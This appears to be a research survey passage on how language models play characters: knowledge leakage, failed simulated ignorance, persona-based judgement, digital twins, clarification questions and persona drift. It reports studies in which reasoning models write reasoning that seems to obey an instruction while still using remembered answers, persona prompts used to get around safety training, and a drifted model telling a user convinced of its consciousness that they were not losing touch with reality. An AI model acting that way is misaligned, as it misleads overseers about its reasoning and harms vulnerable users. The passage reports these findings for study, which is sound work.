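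Zhang also tested six proprietary models, which people can use only through a company's service. Five of them rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in all the main conditions, and Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro never exceeded 9. When the character *could* hear and understand, they passed on the fact about 99% of the time, so they weren't simply refusing everything. The sixth, Claude Sonnet 5.5, leaked foreign speech at 26 points, or 36 when the record included an explicit statement that the character hadn't understood it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open-weight model, did as badly as the small ones.

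Models can learn to keep a boundary, but some keep it only when the input looks a certain way. The open-weight model Gemma-4-31B leaked unheard speech at 51 points with one of Zhang's two sets of prompts and not at all with the other. To find out why, Zhang swapped features between the sets one at a time. Changing only the layout of the scene's record, with the boundary still marked in it, raised the model's leakage from 0 to 62 points, and from 0 to 96 on a new set of scenes.

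Qwen3.8-27B was much less sensitive to the layout, but it rose from 9 to 68 when the character was described differently. With all four features swapped, Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0 to 21 points and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.5 to 13, while the other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1.

A game studio could therefore test a character thoroughly, then bring back a problem it thought it had solved just by tidying up how its software writes out the scene. Zhang's scenes are also short and built from templates, and each contains only one hidden fact. A model that scores near zero on them may not do as well in a long game with a dozen characters and a dozen secrets.

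### Ways of stopping the leak

Zhang told the open-weight models that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand. This lowered net use by about 20 points, from 82 for foreign speech and 87 for unheard speech, so the characters still gave away most of what they shouldn't have known.

Letting a model reason before it answers helped less. It made no difference on average for foreign speech, and it lowered net use of unheard speech by 8.5 points, nearly all of it due to one model, Qwen3.8-27B. GLM-4.7-Flash got worse with reasoning, with its net use of foreign speech rising from 63 to 89 points. In one case it wrote that two people were gossiping in a language the character doesn't understand, and then had the character say where the wallet was. More reasoning helped Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose net use of foreign speech fell from 26 points to 3.

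Another approach is to have the model list what the character can perceive and understand, and then answer from the list. This cut leaks by 65% on average and reduced permitted information by only 2 points. It works if the list is right. Four models kept the hidden fact out of their lists and then leaked almost nothing, but GLM-4.7-Flash included it in 91% of its lists for foreign speech.

Zhang compared several other methods on six open-weight models. In *self-filtering*, the model rewrites the scene from the character's point of view and works from that version. In a *character view*, software rewrites the scene using its own record of who can perceive what. A hidden action becomes "Alex appears to put something away," and a sentence in Japanese becomes a note that somebody said something in Japanese. The first four columns of figures give net use in points, and the last gives the average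 share of replies that used a fact the character was allowed to know.

| Method | Unheard speech | Unknown language | Hidden action | Private message | Permitted facts used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 57 | 31 | 46 | 57 | 89% |
| Rule stated in words | 34 | 32 | 27 | 31 | 96% |
| Self-filtering | 48 | 2 | 22 | 5 | 73% |
| Event deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87% |
| Character view | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87% |

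Self-filtering stopped most leaks of foreign speech and private messages, but it also removed things the character was entitled to know. Qwen3.8-27B reduced a Japanese sentence to "Casey says something in Japanese" even for a character who speaks Japanese. Deleting the whole event also avoids leaks, but the character then can't mention the part it could see, such as Alex putting something away. In a separate comparison, characters reported the visible part of an event in 32% of replies after deletion and in 100% with the character view.

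Across all 11 open-weight models, the character view cut the average leak from 60.7 points to zero without reducing the use of permitted facts. This isn't surprising, since a model can hardly repeat a sentence it never received. The hard part is now giving the software an accurate record of who heard, saw and understood what. A game usually has such a record, but a story that a user types in ordinary prose comes without one. In that case, Zhang suggests falling back on the list and checking it.

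In *Staying In Character*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built something similar for novels. A language model tags each fact in the book with the characters who could know it, whether through taking part, watching, belonging to an organisation or common knowledge. The researchers then check the tags. Inspector Lestrade, for example, shouldn't confirm a deduction that Sherlock Holmes made at Baker Street while Lestrade was elsewhere, even though the deduction is correct.

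With this system, characters correctly refused 81.2% of the questions beyond their knowledge. When Tang and colleagues kept the same facts but switched off the tags, so that every character could retrieve all of them, the figure fell to 49.8%. With ordinary retrieval from the book, it was 10.0%, because the search found the answer and the character gave it. The comparison with other systems is a little unfair, since the same kind of tag determined both which facts a character could retrieve and which questions it was supposed to refuse. The drop when the tags were switched off is better evidence that they help.

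### What no filter can take out

Software can leave Alex's sentence out of the model's input, but the model's weights already contain knowledge of the First World War. Unless a developer trains a vintage model, using only text from before the war, they have to rely on instructions to keep the model from using that knowledge.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, used forecasting questions to measure how well such instructions work. They told nine models to use only what anyone could have known before 2023 and asked for the probability of various later events. Some of these events happened before the models' training data ended and others afterwards. If the instruction had produced real ignorance, the models would have done equally well on both groups, but they did much better on the earlier events. The instruction removed 48% of the advantage they had on those events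 without it.

Human forecasters found the two groups of questions about equally hard, so difficulty doesn't explain the result. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions about the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had an average error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose data stopped in September. The error is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so always saying 50% scores 0.25. The two models did about equally well on events that neither could have known about.

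The models' written reasoning gave little sign of this, since more than 98% of it contained no reference to anything after the cutoff. Models trained specifically to reason made the fewest such references but had the largest remaining advantage. If the same holds for characters, an observatory clerk could avoid every modern word and still be influenced by modern knowledge. However, Li and colleagues didn't ask the models to play a character, and a persona might make some difference.

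Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, did use personas. They had models play survey respondents with little knowledge of a subject and rate obscure products, ingredients and organisations from 1 to 7. For each real item they invented a similar name that the models didn't recognise, such as "Psyllyer humb" for the dietary fibre psyllium husk. They told the models in the prompt that the respondent had never heard of the item. When they asked whether the respondent knew a real item, two of the models each answered no in all 96 replies. Yet across five models, respondents rated real items with a good record 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts.

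That is a small effect. When the models played experts who could use what they knew, they rated good items at least 2.8 points above bad ones. Leaked knowledge may not explain all of the effect. A person who had never heard of psyllium might also prefer "husk" to "humb", because only "husk" is a word. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had no human respondents for comparison. But the study does show that a character's denial that it knows something is poor evidence of ignorance.

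*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes the same difficulty with simulated students, who rarely make as many mistakes as real ones. It proposes a supervisor model that estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact or method. If the estimate is 30%, the supervisor lets the character use it 30% of the time. This would suit a clerk who might or might not have read about a recent comet, but it depends on the supervisor accurately estimating what clerks knew.

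### Why models leak

Zhang's explanation is that models trained on fiction may continue a scene from the narrator's position, where everything in the scene is available. Fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and describes what the characters failed to notice. As evidence, Zhang had models write the character's line as the scene's author instead of speaking as the character. The models leaked 76 points of foreign speech and 81 of unheard speech, only about 6 points less than in role-play.

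This result fits the explanation but doesn't test it, because Zhang didn't examine the training data or the models' internal activity. A model that repeats whatever seems relevant to the question would also leak about equally in both roles.

Li and colleagues blame a later stage of training, in which developers reward a reasoning model both for following instructions and for reaching correct answers. These goals conflict when the instruction is to ignore the correct answer. The model may then learn to produce reasoning that appears to follow the instruction but still arrives at the answer it remembers. This would account for the larger gaps in reasoning models, though Li and colleagues didn't vary the training to check. It fits less well with Claude Sonnet 5.5, which kept Zhang's boundaries better when it reasoned more. But the tasks differ, because Sonnet's character had a clear record of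 what it could perceive, whereas a model told to forecast as if it were 2022 has to work out for itself which of its hunches depend on later information.

Neither explanation predicts that rearranging a scene's record would raise a model's score from 0 to 62 points, or that the detail responsible would differ between models. Gemma-4-31B may have learned to withhold information from examples that resembled only one of Zhang's two layouts. To test the explanation from fiction, researchers could train one model on stories with all-seeing narrators and another on stories told only by people who were there, then ask both what Mira heard.

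## Does a persona make a model read a text as such a person would?

A model can limit itself to what its character would know and still interpret a remark differently than the character would. Two people who know the same facts may disagree about whether a joke was an insult, and a persona such as "a 60-year-old woman from Osaka" should help a model work out how she would interpret it. Offensiveness is a good subject for testing this because researchers have asked many people to judge the same posts and recorded details such as their age and nationality. They can therefore compare a model's answers with those of real people who fit the persona.

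### Splitting a judgement into parts

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, treat each person's judgement of a post as a sum:

judgement = baseline + group shift + residual

The judgement is 1 if the person finds the post offensive and 0 if not. The *baseline* is the share of people in general who find it offensive. The *group shift* is the difference, for this post, between that share and the share among people of this person's background. The *residual* is everything else about the person, such as their sense of humour or their mood that morning.

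Suppose 40% of all readers find a joke about Canada offensive, but 55% of Canadians do. If taking offence counts as 1 and not taking offence as 0, each Canadian's response is the sum of the overall average (0.40), the difference for Canadians (0.15) and an individual difference. The individual difference is 0.45 for a Canadian who takes offence and −0.55 for one who doesn't. Nationality contributes 0.15 in both cases, so a model can't use it to distinguish between the two.

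The researchers used three collections of judgements, called DICES, D3CODE and POPQUORN, with an average of 81, 33 and 9 people judging each item. They tested models in three conditions. Some models saw only the post. Others also saw the rater's background and had to predict whether it would make this person more or less likely than most to take offence. In the third condition, the model first had to write out how that background might affect a reading of this post. These are the averages for nine models that had no extra training for the task:

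| What the model worked from | Right about individuals | Error for groups | Error for all raters together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 58.7% | 0.263 | 0.191 |
| Post and background | 58.9% | 0.230 | 0.132 |
| Post, background and reasoning about it | 58.8% | 0.235 | 0.128 |

The first column of figures weights offensive and inoffensive judgements equally, so guessing would score 50%. The errors are squared differences between the predicted and actual shares of people who found a post offensive.

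The background made almost no difference for individuals, and slightly worsened the results in four models that the team trained on such judgements. But the error fell for groups, and by about a third for all raters together.

### Why averaging brings out the group shift

A model that ignores nationality predicts 0.40 for every Canadian who reads the joke, and one that uses it predicts 0.55. The better prediction lowers the expected squared error on a single Canadian's yes or no only from 0.27 to about 0.25, because nearly all of the error comes from the residual.

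Now suppose the two models have to predict the average answer of 50 Canadians. Some residuals are positive and others negative, so they mostly cancel out, but all 50 people share the group shift. The better prediction now lowers the error from about 0.027 to 0.005. In general, for n people whose residuals are independent and have variance σ²:

expected squared error = error in the model's estimate of the average + σ²/n

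Better information about groups can reduce only the first term. The second term hides this improvement when there is one person, but it almost disappears when there are 50.

Part of the gain for all raters together may arise simply because the model's answers vary. A model given only the post gives the same answer for everyone who rated it, so its predicted share of yes answers is always 0% or 100%. If the true share is 43% and the model answers no, the squared error is about 0.18. A model given a different background each time will answer yes for some raters and no for others, and almost any mixture comes closer to the true share. A prediction of 30%, for example, would have a squared error of about 0.02. Even backgrounds shuffled at random among the raters might produce some of this gain.

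Other evidence in the study partly avoids that problem. The models also had to estimate the baseline directly, as a number between 0 and 1. When given only the post, they put the baseline below 0.1 for 37% of posts, although it was actually that low for only 17%. When they were also given a rater's background, the share fell from 37% to about 26%. Information about a single rater apparently made the models less likely to predict that everybody would agree.

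Human raters' judgements differ only slightly between groups. No single attribute, such as age, gender or country, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in people's judgements of the same post. Raters agreed with each other 63% to 71% of the time, and belonging to the same group raised this by at most 3.1 percentage points. Combinations of attributes may explain more, but the collections contain too few people with each combination to measure this reliably.

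The groundskeeper's job strongly affected which meaning of "pitch" was likely, but someone's age or nationality only slightly affects how likely they are to be offended. Even a model that knew exactly how each nationality reacts would therefore mostly be guessing about any one person.

### Stating a background and reasoning about it

When the models were only given a rater's background, they nearly always predicted that it would make no difference. Models that had to reason about the background first were better at identifying which groups take offence more easily.

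In one example, a post targeted Canadians, and 43% of raters found it offensive. A model that saw only the post estimated that 10% would. When given a Canadian rater's background, it estimated 30% but predicted no shift. With reasoning added, it estimated 40% and correctly predicted that this rater took offence.

Reasoning could also lead a model to predict an exception to a group's usual tendency. Japanese raters were generally less likely than others to call a post offensive, but a model correctly predicted that one of them would object to a post on a historically sensitive topic. As in *TimeChara*, a separate step helped models use knowledge they already had.

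The improvement was modest, however. When a group's reaction to a post differed from its usual tendency, the models that reasoned were less than four percentage points better than chance at predicting the direction of the difference. Wang and colleagues also replaced the shifts predicted by Llama 3.3 70B with shifts taken at random from other posts. Its score for individuals rose from 0.458 to 0.500, where 1 is perfect. Replacing its baselines with the true ones raised the score to 0.549. At least for this model, knowing how people in general react to a post helped more than its predictions of how groups differ.

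The model's written reasoning also reveals stereotypes. In the Canadian example, it suggested that women are more sensitive to certain kinds of offence.

### How the wording of a persona changes the result

A persona is itself text that the model has to interpret. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, compared nine ways of wording one. Each wording assigned the role with "You are", with "Think of", or with a short interview in which the persona answers questions about itself, and indicated the background with a phrase such as "a Hispanic woman", with category labels like those on a form, or with a name such as "Ms. Garcia". Five open-weight models then wrote self-descriptions and answered survey questions as people from various groups.

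When an English prompt told the model OLMo 2 32B to think of a Hispanic person, 98.8% of its self-descriptions were in another language, but none were when the same label appeared in an interview. Labels also led models to use words such as "resilience" for Black personas and "heritage" for all personas who weren't White. Such words were less common when prompts used names or interviews, but the models sometimes mistook surnames associated with Black Americans for French ones, and one described a Mr. Jeanbaptiste as a history enthusiast from Paris.

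Self-descriptions show how a model speaks as a persona, which is only indirect evidence of how it would read a text as that persona. The survey answers are slightly more direct evidence. In the best model, the interview format brought the spread of answers somewhat closer to that of real people. Llama 3.3 70B matched that spread worse than random answers did, although it was good at picking each group's most common opinion. In 88% of cases it gave a single answer a probability above 99.9%, so a group in which 60% of people agree would appear unanimous.

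### Personas that make a model refuse

Some models refuse to give a persona's reading. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 open-weight models how 15 kinds of people would classify various texts. The models refused 14.7% of the time when judging offensiveness, 5.6% when judging politeness, and 1.4% when deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

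Refusals also depended on the persona. Averaged over models and tasks, the refusal rate was 14.7% for the persona of a Black person and 12.3% for a White person, but 4.3% for a man and 4.2% for an able-bodied person. A researcher using such a model to simulate a panel of readers could therefore lose many responses from its Black and White members on the posts where race might matter.

Still, the choice of model mattered most, followed by the task and then the persona. Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the offensiveness questions, while Qwen 2.5 32B refused none. Refusals mostly became rarer in newer versions, though Google's Gemma 2 models refused more than the first Gemma models. Telling the model that it had to pick an answer also reduced refusals. All 16 models were small or medium-sized and came from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

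### Norms that a user only implies

A model may also need to understand a user whose background nobody has described. For example, a woman's earlier conversations might show that her father-in-law makes the family's medical decisions. If she then asks, "Should I have the operation?", a good answer might include advice on how to discuss it with him.

Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026), in *CCBENCH*, tested this with 60 simulated users from six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. Each user follows some of the culture's norms about health and rejects others, so a model can't succeed by guessing the culture and applying a stereotype. Eighteen earlier conversations reveal these preferences without naming the culture. The model then answers 52 real questions from health forums, and GPT-5.2 checks whether each answer takes the user's preferences into account.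 GPT-5.2 was also one of the five models tested, and had these results:

| What the model received with the question | Adapted to norms the user follows | Adapted to norms the user rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.5% | 47.3% |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5% | 51.7% |
| Earlier conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3% | 52.5% |
| The norms, stated outright | 22.2% | 50.9% |

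The scores for rejected norms are much better, but they hardly depend on what the model knew about the user, because an ordinary answer that never mentions the father-in-law already suits a woman who wants to decide for herself. The scores for norms that users follow are more informative. They rose when the model had the conversations and again when it was told to look for cues, but they were still low when the prompt stated the norms outright. Missed hints therefore explain only part of the model's failure.

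The checklist may explain some of the rest, since a good doctor might not work every one of a patient's customs into a single answer about a rash. The grading was also rough, since the grading model agreed with two human graders 64% and 62% of the time, and they agreed with each other 74% of the time. A language model also wrote the earlier conversations, so the hints may differ from those that real patients give.

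### The charge that personas flatten groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) that the problems with demographic personas begin in training. Online text seldom identifies its author's background. When a text does mention that somebody is blind, a sighted person may well have written it, so a model told to respond as a blind person may repeat sighted people's ideas about blind people. Training also rewards a model for predicting the most likely text, which favours a group's typical opinion over the range of opinions within the group.

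To test the first claim, they asked members of a group to answer questions as themselves and asked outsiders to answer as if they belonged to the group. They then measured which answers four models from 2023 resembled more. On questions about what it is like to belong to the group, the models were closer to the outsiders in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision and in 23 of 24 for White people. Asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 explained that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border, whereas a blind person with views on immigration would probably have stated them sooner.

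The models' answers also varied less than people's. When the researchers sorted answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Sampling the models' words more randomly didn't solve this, because GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers varied as much as people's.

This criticism is weakest for the kind of reading discussed so far. When the task was to explain whether a message was toxic, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson found no sign that models sounded more like outsiders, because neither personas nor people's own identities made much difference to the answers. That fits the small shifts between groups in the later study of offensiveness. Wang and colleagues also accept that personas may be useful for pilot studies, and suggest describing people by something other than race or gender. For generating varied responses, random details such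 as a cat called George and a favourite meal usually worked at least as well as those identities.

### Interviews instead of labels

If labels contain too little information about a person, a developer can give the model more. A *digital twin* is a model that answers as one particular person, using information that person supplied. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that no set of inputs captures anyone completely, but a long interview could contain some of what the formula above leaves in the residual.

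Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, and have since updated the test with a current model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to each participant for about two hours about their life story and views on society. The participants also filled in surveys. The researchers then had Claude answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as each participant would. They withheld the participant's own answer to the question and removed questions that overlapped with the interview.

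| Source of the answer | Matched the person's own answer |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographic labels | 60.4% |
| Claude with a paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
| Claude with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with both | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic labels did barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. With labels alone, Claude's answers matched the person's 61% of the time and matched the answers it gave with no information about the person 75% of the time. With the interview and surveys, its answers matched the person's 73% of the time and the no-information answers 64% of the time.

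Richer information also reduced the flattening but did not eliminate it. Simulated answers varied 70% as much as human answers when the model was given labels, and 87% as much when it was given the interview and surveys. An open-weight model trained on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the same questions did better still, matching people's answers 75.2% of the time.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much less benefit from detailed information. They gave a model, mostly GPT-4.1, each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions to create a "twin" of that person. They then ran 19 new studies with the same people and compared the twins' answers with theirs on 164 outcomes. On a scale where 1 means no difference from the person's answer, the twins scored 0.748, personas with only demographic labels scored 0.746 and random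 answers scored 0.629.

The twins were better at ranking people. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with people's own, compared with 0.15 for demographic personas. Peng and colleagues explain how ranking can improve while accuracy doesn't. Suppose two similar people rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A demographic persona gives 3 for both, so it is off by one each time. Twins might give 3 and 5, which are also off by one but correctly show who feels less in control.

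The two studies used different models and measures, but the choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. Park and colleagues used interviews about people's lives and opinions, together with survey answers, to predict other opinions. They estimate that the interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions, and information from which the answers could be inferred for about four in ten. For instance, a full-time student is unlikely to have a supervisor at work. The new studies by Peng and colleagues asked about subjects much further from the information the twins were given, such as privacy, luxury goods and the creativity of ideas. When Park and colleagues tried to predict behavior in games played for real money, their interviews didn't improve predictions either.

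A model can also infer that a student has no supervisor without reading the question as the student would. Both studies tested whether a model could predict people's answers, which it can often do from facts about their lives. They weren't designed to test whether it would misunderstand a sentence the way a particular person does.

The twins' mistakes suggest that this would be difficult. On questions with objectively correct answers, they tended to answer everything correctly, while the people they represented did not. A detailed background doesn't necessarily remove this curse of knowledge. In the study by Park and colleagues, simulated players made choices closer to the most profitable ones than real people did, and adding interviews and surveys made no measurable difference. The same fault would matter to a hospital that tests a leaflet on simulated patients. Some real patients take "your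 test was negative" as bad news, but a model that has learned what the phrase means may never make that mistake, even when given a two-hour interview with one of them.

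## What happens when a conversation goes outside the given background?

Even a two-hour interview leaves out most of what a person might talk about next, and a character sheet leaves out more, so eventually someone says something the background doesn't cover. In a long conversation, a model may also stop behaving as its background describes, or the background may clash with what the model learned in training.

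### Answering without asking

A listener who can't tell what a speaker means can ask. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023), by Omar Shaikh and others, compared how often people and language models take steps like this in conversation. According to the summary in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025), models were 77.5% less likely to do so and often presumed common ground instead.

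Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, then looked at logs of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns, while users asked the assistants for clarification in 6% of theirs. Users also corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns, compared with only 3% in another set of conversations where a person played the assistant.

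The human assistants asked for clarification as rarely as the models did, so a low rate of clarification doesn't by itself explain why users had to correct the models so often. But the human assistants asked many more follow-up questions, and they seldom said more than the user wanted (5% of turns, against 45% for the models). The comparison is rough because the tasks differed.

Misunderstandings also clustered. In one set of logs, users corrected or reworded something 12% of the time at the start and 30% of the time right after an earlier correction. Some of this increase may simply be because hard requests go wrong more than once.

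Models often fail to ask for clarification even when they can tell that a question is unclear. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. One was "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones, though they also called many clear questions ambiguous. When simply given the question, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time.

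Su and Cardie also tried adding relevant Wikipedia passages to the input. The answers became more accurate, but the models asked even fewer questions. So adding background to help a model interpret its users may also make it less likely to ask when that background doesn't make a user's meaning clear.

Newer systems do a little better. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three research agents, which search the web many times and then write a long report. The researchers removed the limits, technical terms and preferences from detailed research questions. The ranges below cover three collections of questions.

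| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption and went on | Showed no sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 13–18% | 8–33% | 55–74% |
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1% | 13–51% | 48–87% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2% | 6–18% | 80–93% |

GPT-5.4's scores for answering the original question fell by 26% to 65%. Its citations supported its claims about as often as before, so a user would see a well-sourced report on a slightly different question. In one case, a question about a drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the operation, and DR Tulu's report shifted towards bleeding from the lungs. The agents' search terms came less from the user's question and more from what the models had learned in training.

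Training can change this reluctance. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained to judge when a question is worth asking. The agent asked a question in response to 86% of vague instructions. When the test also included clear instructions, it correctly decided whether to ask 84% of the time.

### Measuring a gap in what the system knows

To decide whether to ask, a system needs some sign that its background is too thin. Baskar, Verelakar and colleagues (2025), in *(CPER) From Guessing to Asking*, calculate one from the model's own drafts. For each message, the model writes five possible replies along with guesses about what the user is like. The software turns these into embeddings and computes:

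gap = 1 + α × uncertainty − β × fit

*Uncertainty* is higher when the five drafts differ more. *Fit* is the similarity between the current guess about the user and the guesses from earlier in the conversation. The developer sets the weights α and β. In an invented example where both weights are 1, an uncertainty of 0.05 and a fit of 0.9 give a gap of 0.15, while an uncertainty of 0.3 and a fit of 0.4 give a gap of 0.9. The model then receives the gap, criticises its first draft, picks out the relevant facts about the user and writes a final reply.

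When a user said they enjoyed science fiction with strong world-building, an ordinary model suggested *Star Wars*, while CPER asked whether the user was drawn more to the technology or to how the society worked. Seven specialists in language technology compared CPER's replies with those of four other methods. They chose CPER's replies 54% of the time in conversations about films and 42% of the time in conversations offering emotional support. The runner-up in each was chosen about 18% of the time. But the specialists agreed with each other only slightly, so their preferences are weak evidence that CPER understood users better.

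The formula also can't detect a meaning that is missing from every draft, because it measures only how much the drafts disagree. The groundskeeper who had ruled out sales talks was 95% sure that "pitch" meant grass. Five drafts from a model in his position would all be about grass, so the measured uncertainty would be low and the system would be unlikely to ask what the speaker meant.

### How late is too late to ask?

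An agent working through a long task must also decide when to ask. It might build a report on calendar quarters before learning that the user meant the company's fiscal quarters. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured the harm from such delays by withholding a piece of information and supplying it at different points in the task.

If the goal was unclear and nobody clarified it, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts on 40% of tasks. Full instructions raised this to 80%. Success was 78% when the goal was clarified a tenth of the way through, 50% at three tenths and 39% at seven tenths. Missing data sources were easier to recover from, and learning about them still helped a little halfway through. Learning about them at nine tenths was worse than never finding out, with 25% success compared with 33%. Some of these figures are based on only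 a handful of tasks.

On their own, models asked questions too late or not at all. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came, on average, 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, with its first question coming halfway through on average. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking more questions also isn't always better. *LHAW* (2026) judged that GPT-5.2 asked unnecessary questions in 38% of the trials where it asked any.

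### Personas that wear off

A background can stop working even when it covers everything a speaker says. As a conversation goes on, the model may behave less and less like the person described in its prompt, which researchers call *persona drift*. One proposed cause is that the prompt makes up a shrinking share of the input and gets less of the model's attention.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, by having them play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. In 1,200 conversations of 28 turns, AI judges regularly rated how strongly the symptoms showed. Repeating the whole persona from time to time reduced drift by 35% to 38%, and a two-sentence reminder reduced it by 22% to 27%. Intervening only when the ratings showed drift worked no better than intervening on a fixed schedule.

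In the best method, a second model checked which symptoms had faded or become exaggerated and wrote a short instruction about them. This reduced drift by 87%. The comparison with other methods somewhat favors this one, because the second model saw the same ratings that the researchers used to measure drift.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained the persona to last. They had noticed that simulated patients with depression tend to be "cured" after a few kind words. Their main measure is the share of a character's lines that agree with its description:

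consistency = (1/T) × Σₜ J(P, rₜ)

P is the description, rₜ is the character's line at turn t, and T is the number of lines. J is 1 if a judging model finds the line consistent and 0 if it doesn't. Two other measures check whether a line contradicts earlier lines and whether questions about the character would still get the same answers.

The researchers trained a small Llama model to produce consistent lines more often, using the first measure as the reward. The consistency score rose by 58.5% for a casual conversation partner, 37.6% for a patient and 20.6% for a student, and it stayed high in conversations of up to 60 turns.

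People change during a conversation, and Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their method may penalise changes that make sense. A simulated patient who never improves, whatever the therapist says, would score perfectly, but a trainee practising on that patient couldn't tell good advice from bad.

### Drifting away from the Assistant

The ordinary assistant is also a character, according to Marks and colleagues, and it can drift too. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded its internal activity as long lists of numbers. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the default assistant to get a direction, which they call the Assistant Axis. A model's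 position along this axis shows how closely its behavior resembles the usual assistant's.

They then ran conversations of up to 15 turns with other AI models playing the users. Help with coding and writing kept the models close to the Assistant, while therapy-like conversations and philosophical conversations about AI moved them well away from it. The messages that moved them most were those that pressed the model to reflect on itself, asked it to describe what it experiences, requested writing in a particular voice, or revealed emotional distress.

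A model's position depended much more on the latest message than on its previous position. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it moved back towards the Assistant and, when asked to help with a fake passport, refused half the time.

Drift can seriously affect the user. When one simulated user became convinced that Qwen was conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality."

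To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call *activation capping*:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal activity at one layer, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it, and τ is the minimum allowed position. If the minimum is 10 and the position is 12, nothing changes. If the position is 7, the formula adds 3. The researchers tested this on prompts that used a persona to get around the models' safety training. Applying the formula to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful replies to these prompts by nearly 60%, without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the conversation about consciousness with the minimum in place, Qwen responded more cautiously.

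These are small models by current standards, and no real users took part. The method also stabilises only the Assistant character. A developer who wants an observatory clerk has the opposite problem, because the clerk tends to turn back into the Assistant. Pushing models away from the Assistant made them take on roles more fully. Qwen, playing an economist, stopped saying that Alibaba had developed it and claimed to have been born in São Paulo. When pushed further, the models often became mystical.

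### When the background and the training disagree

Training also overrides the prompt when the patient recovers too quickly. The prompt describes a depressed person, but post-training rewarded the model for being cheerful and helpful.

On matters of fact, neither source should always take priority. If the ferryman's record says that the bridge reopened on Wednesday, the model should believe it, because the training text can't contain this morning's news. If a visitor asks why the Moon landing of 1959 failed, the model should rely on what it learned in training. This question is *loaded*, meaning it takes something false for granted. A model can correct the false part or accommodate it, as Bob did with Alice's sister. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, which tests models on loaded political questions, warns that accommodation can let misinformation into the common ground.

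So the model has to judge which source is more likely to be right, which is easier if the input shows where each statement came from and when. For example, the model should trust "Open to walkers since Wednesday" more if it appears in a record that the software keeps than if it comes from a stranger who wants to cross for free.

Accurate background can also get in the way. In *ContextEcho* (2026), Ding, Yu and colleagues copied long programming sessions at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question. When asked "What's your favorite programming language?", a model that would normally say it has no preferences might choose Python and explain why. In tests based on one long session, 17 of 23 models departed noticeably further from their usual assistant behavior than they did after meaningless filler of the same length.

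The change often appeared at the earliest point tested and didn't steadily grow. Unrelated sessions produced a similar effect, so having real programming work in the input seems to matter more than its length or exact content. A preference for Python is harmless, but some models also began adding explanations when told to output only a single command. On the original task, the same history made the models better at using their tools. One short reminder of how to behave restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested, though control experiments suggest that other interruptions might work too.

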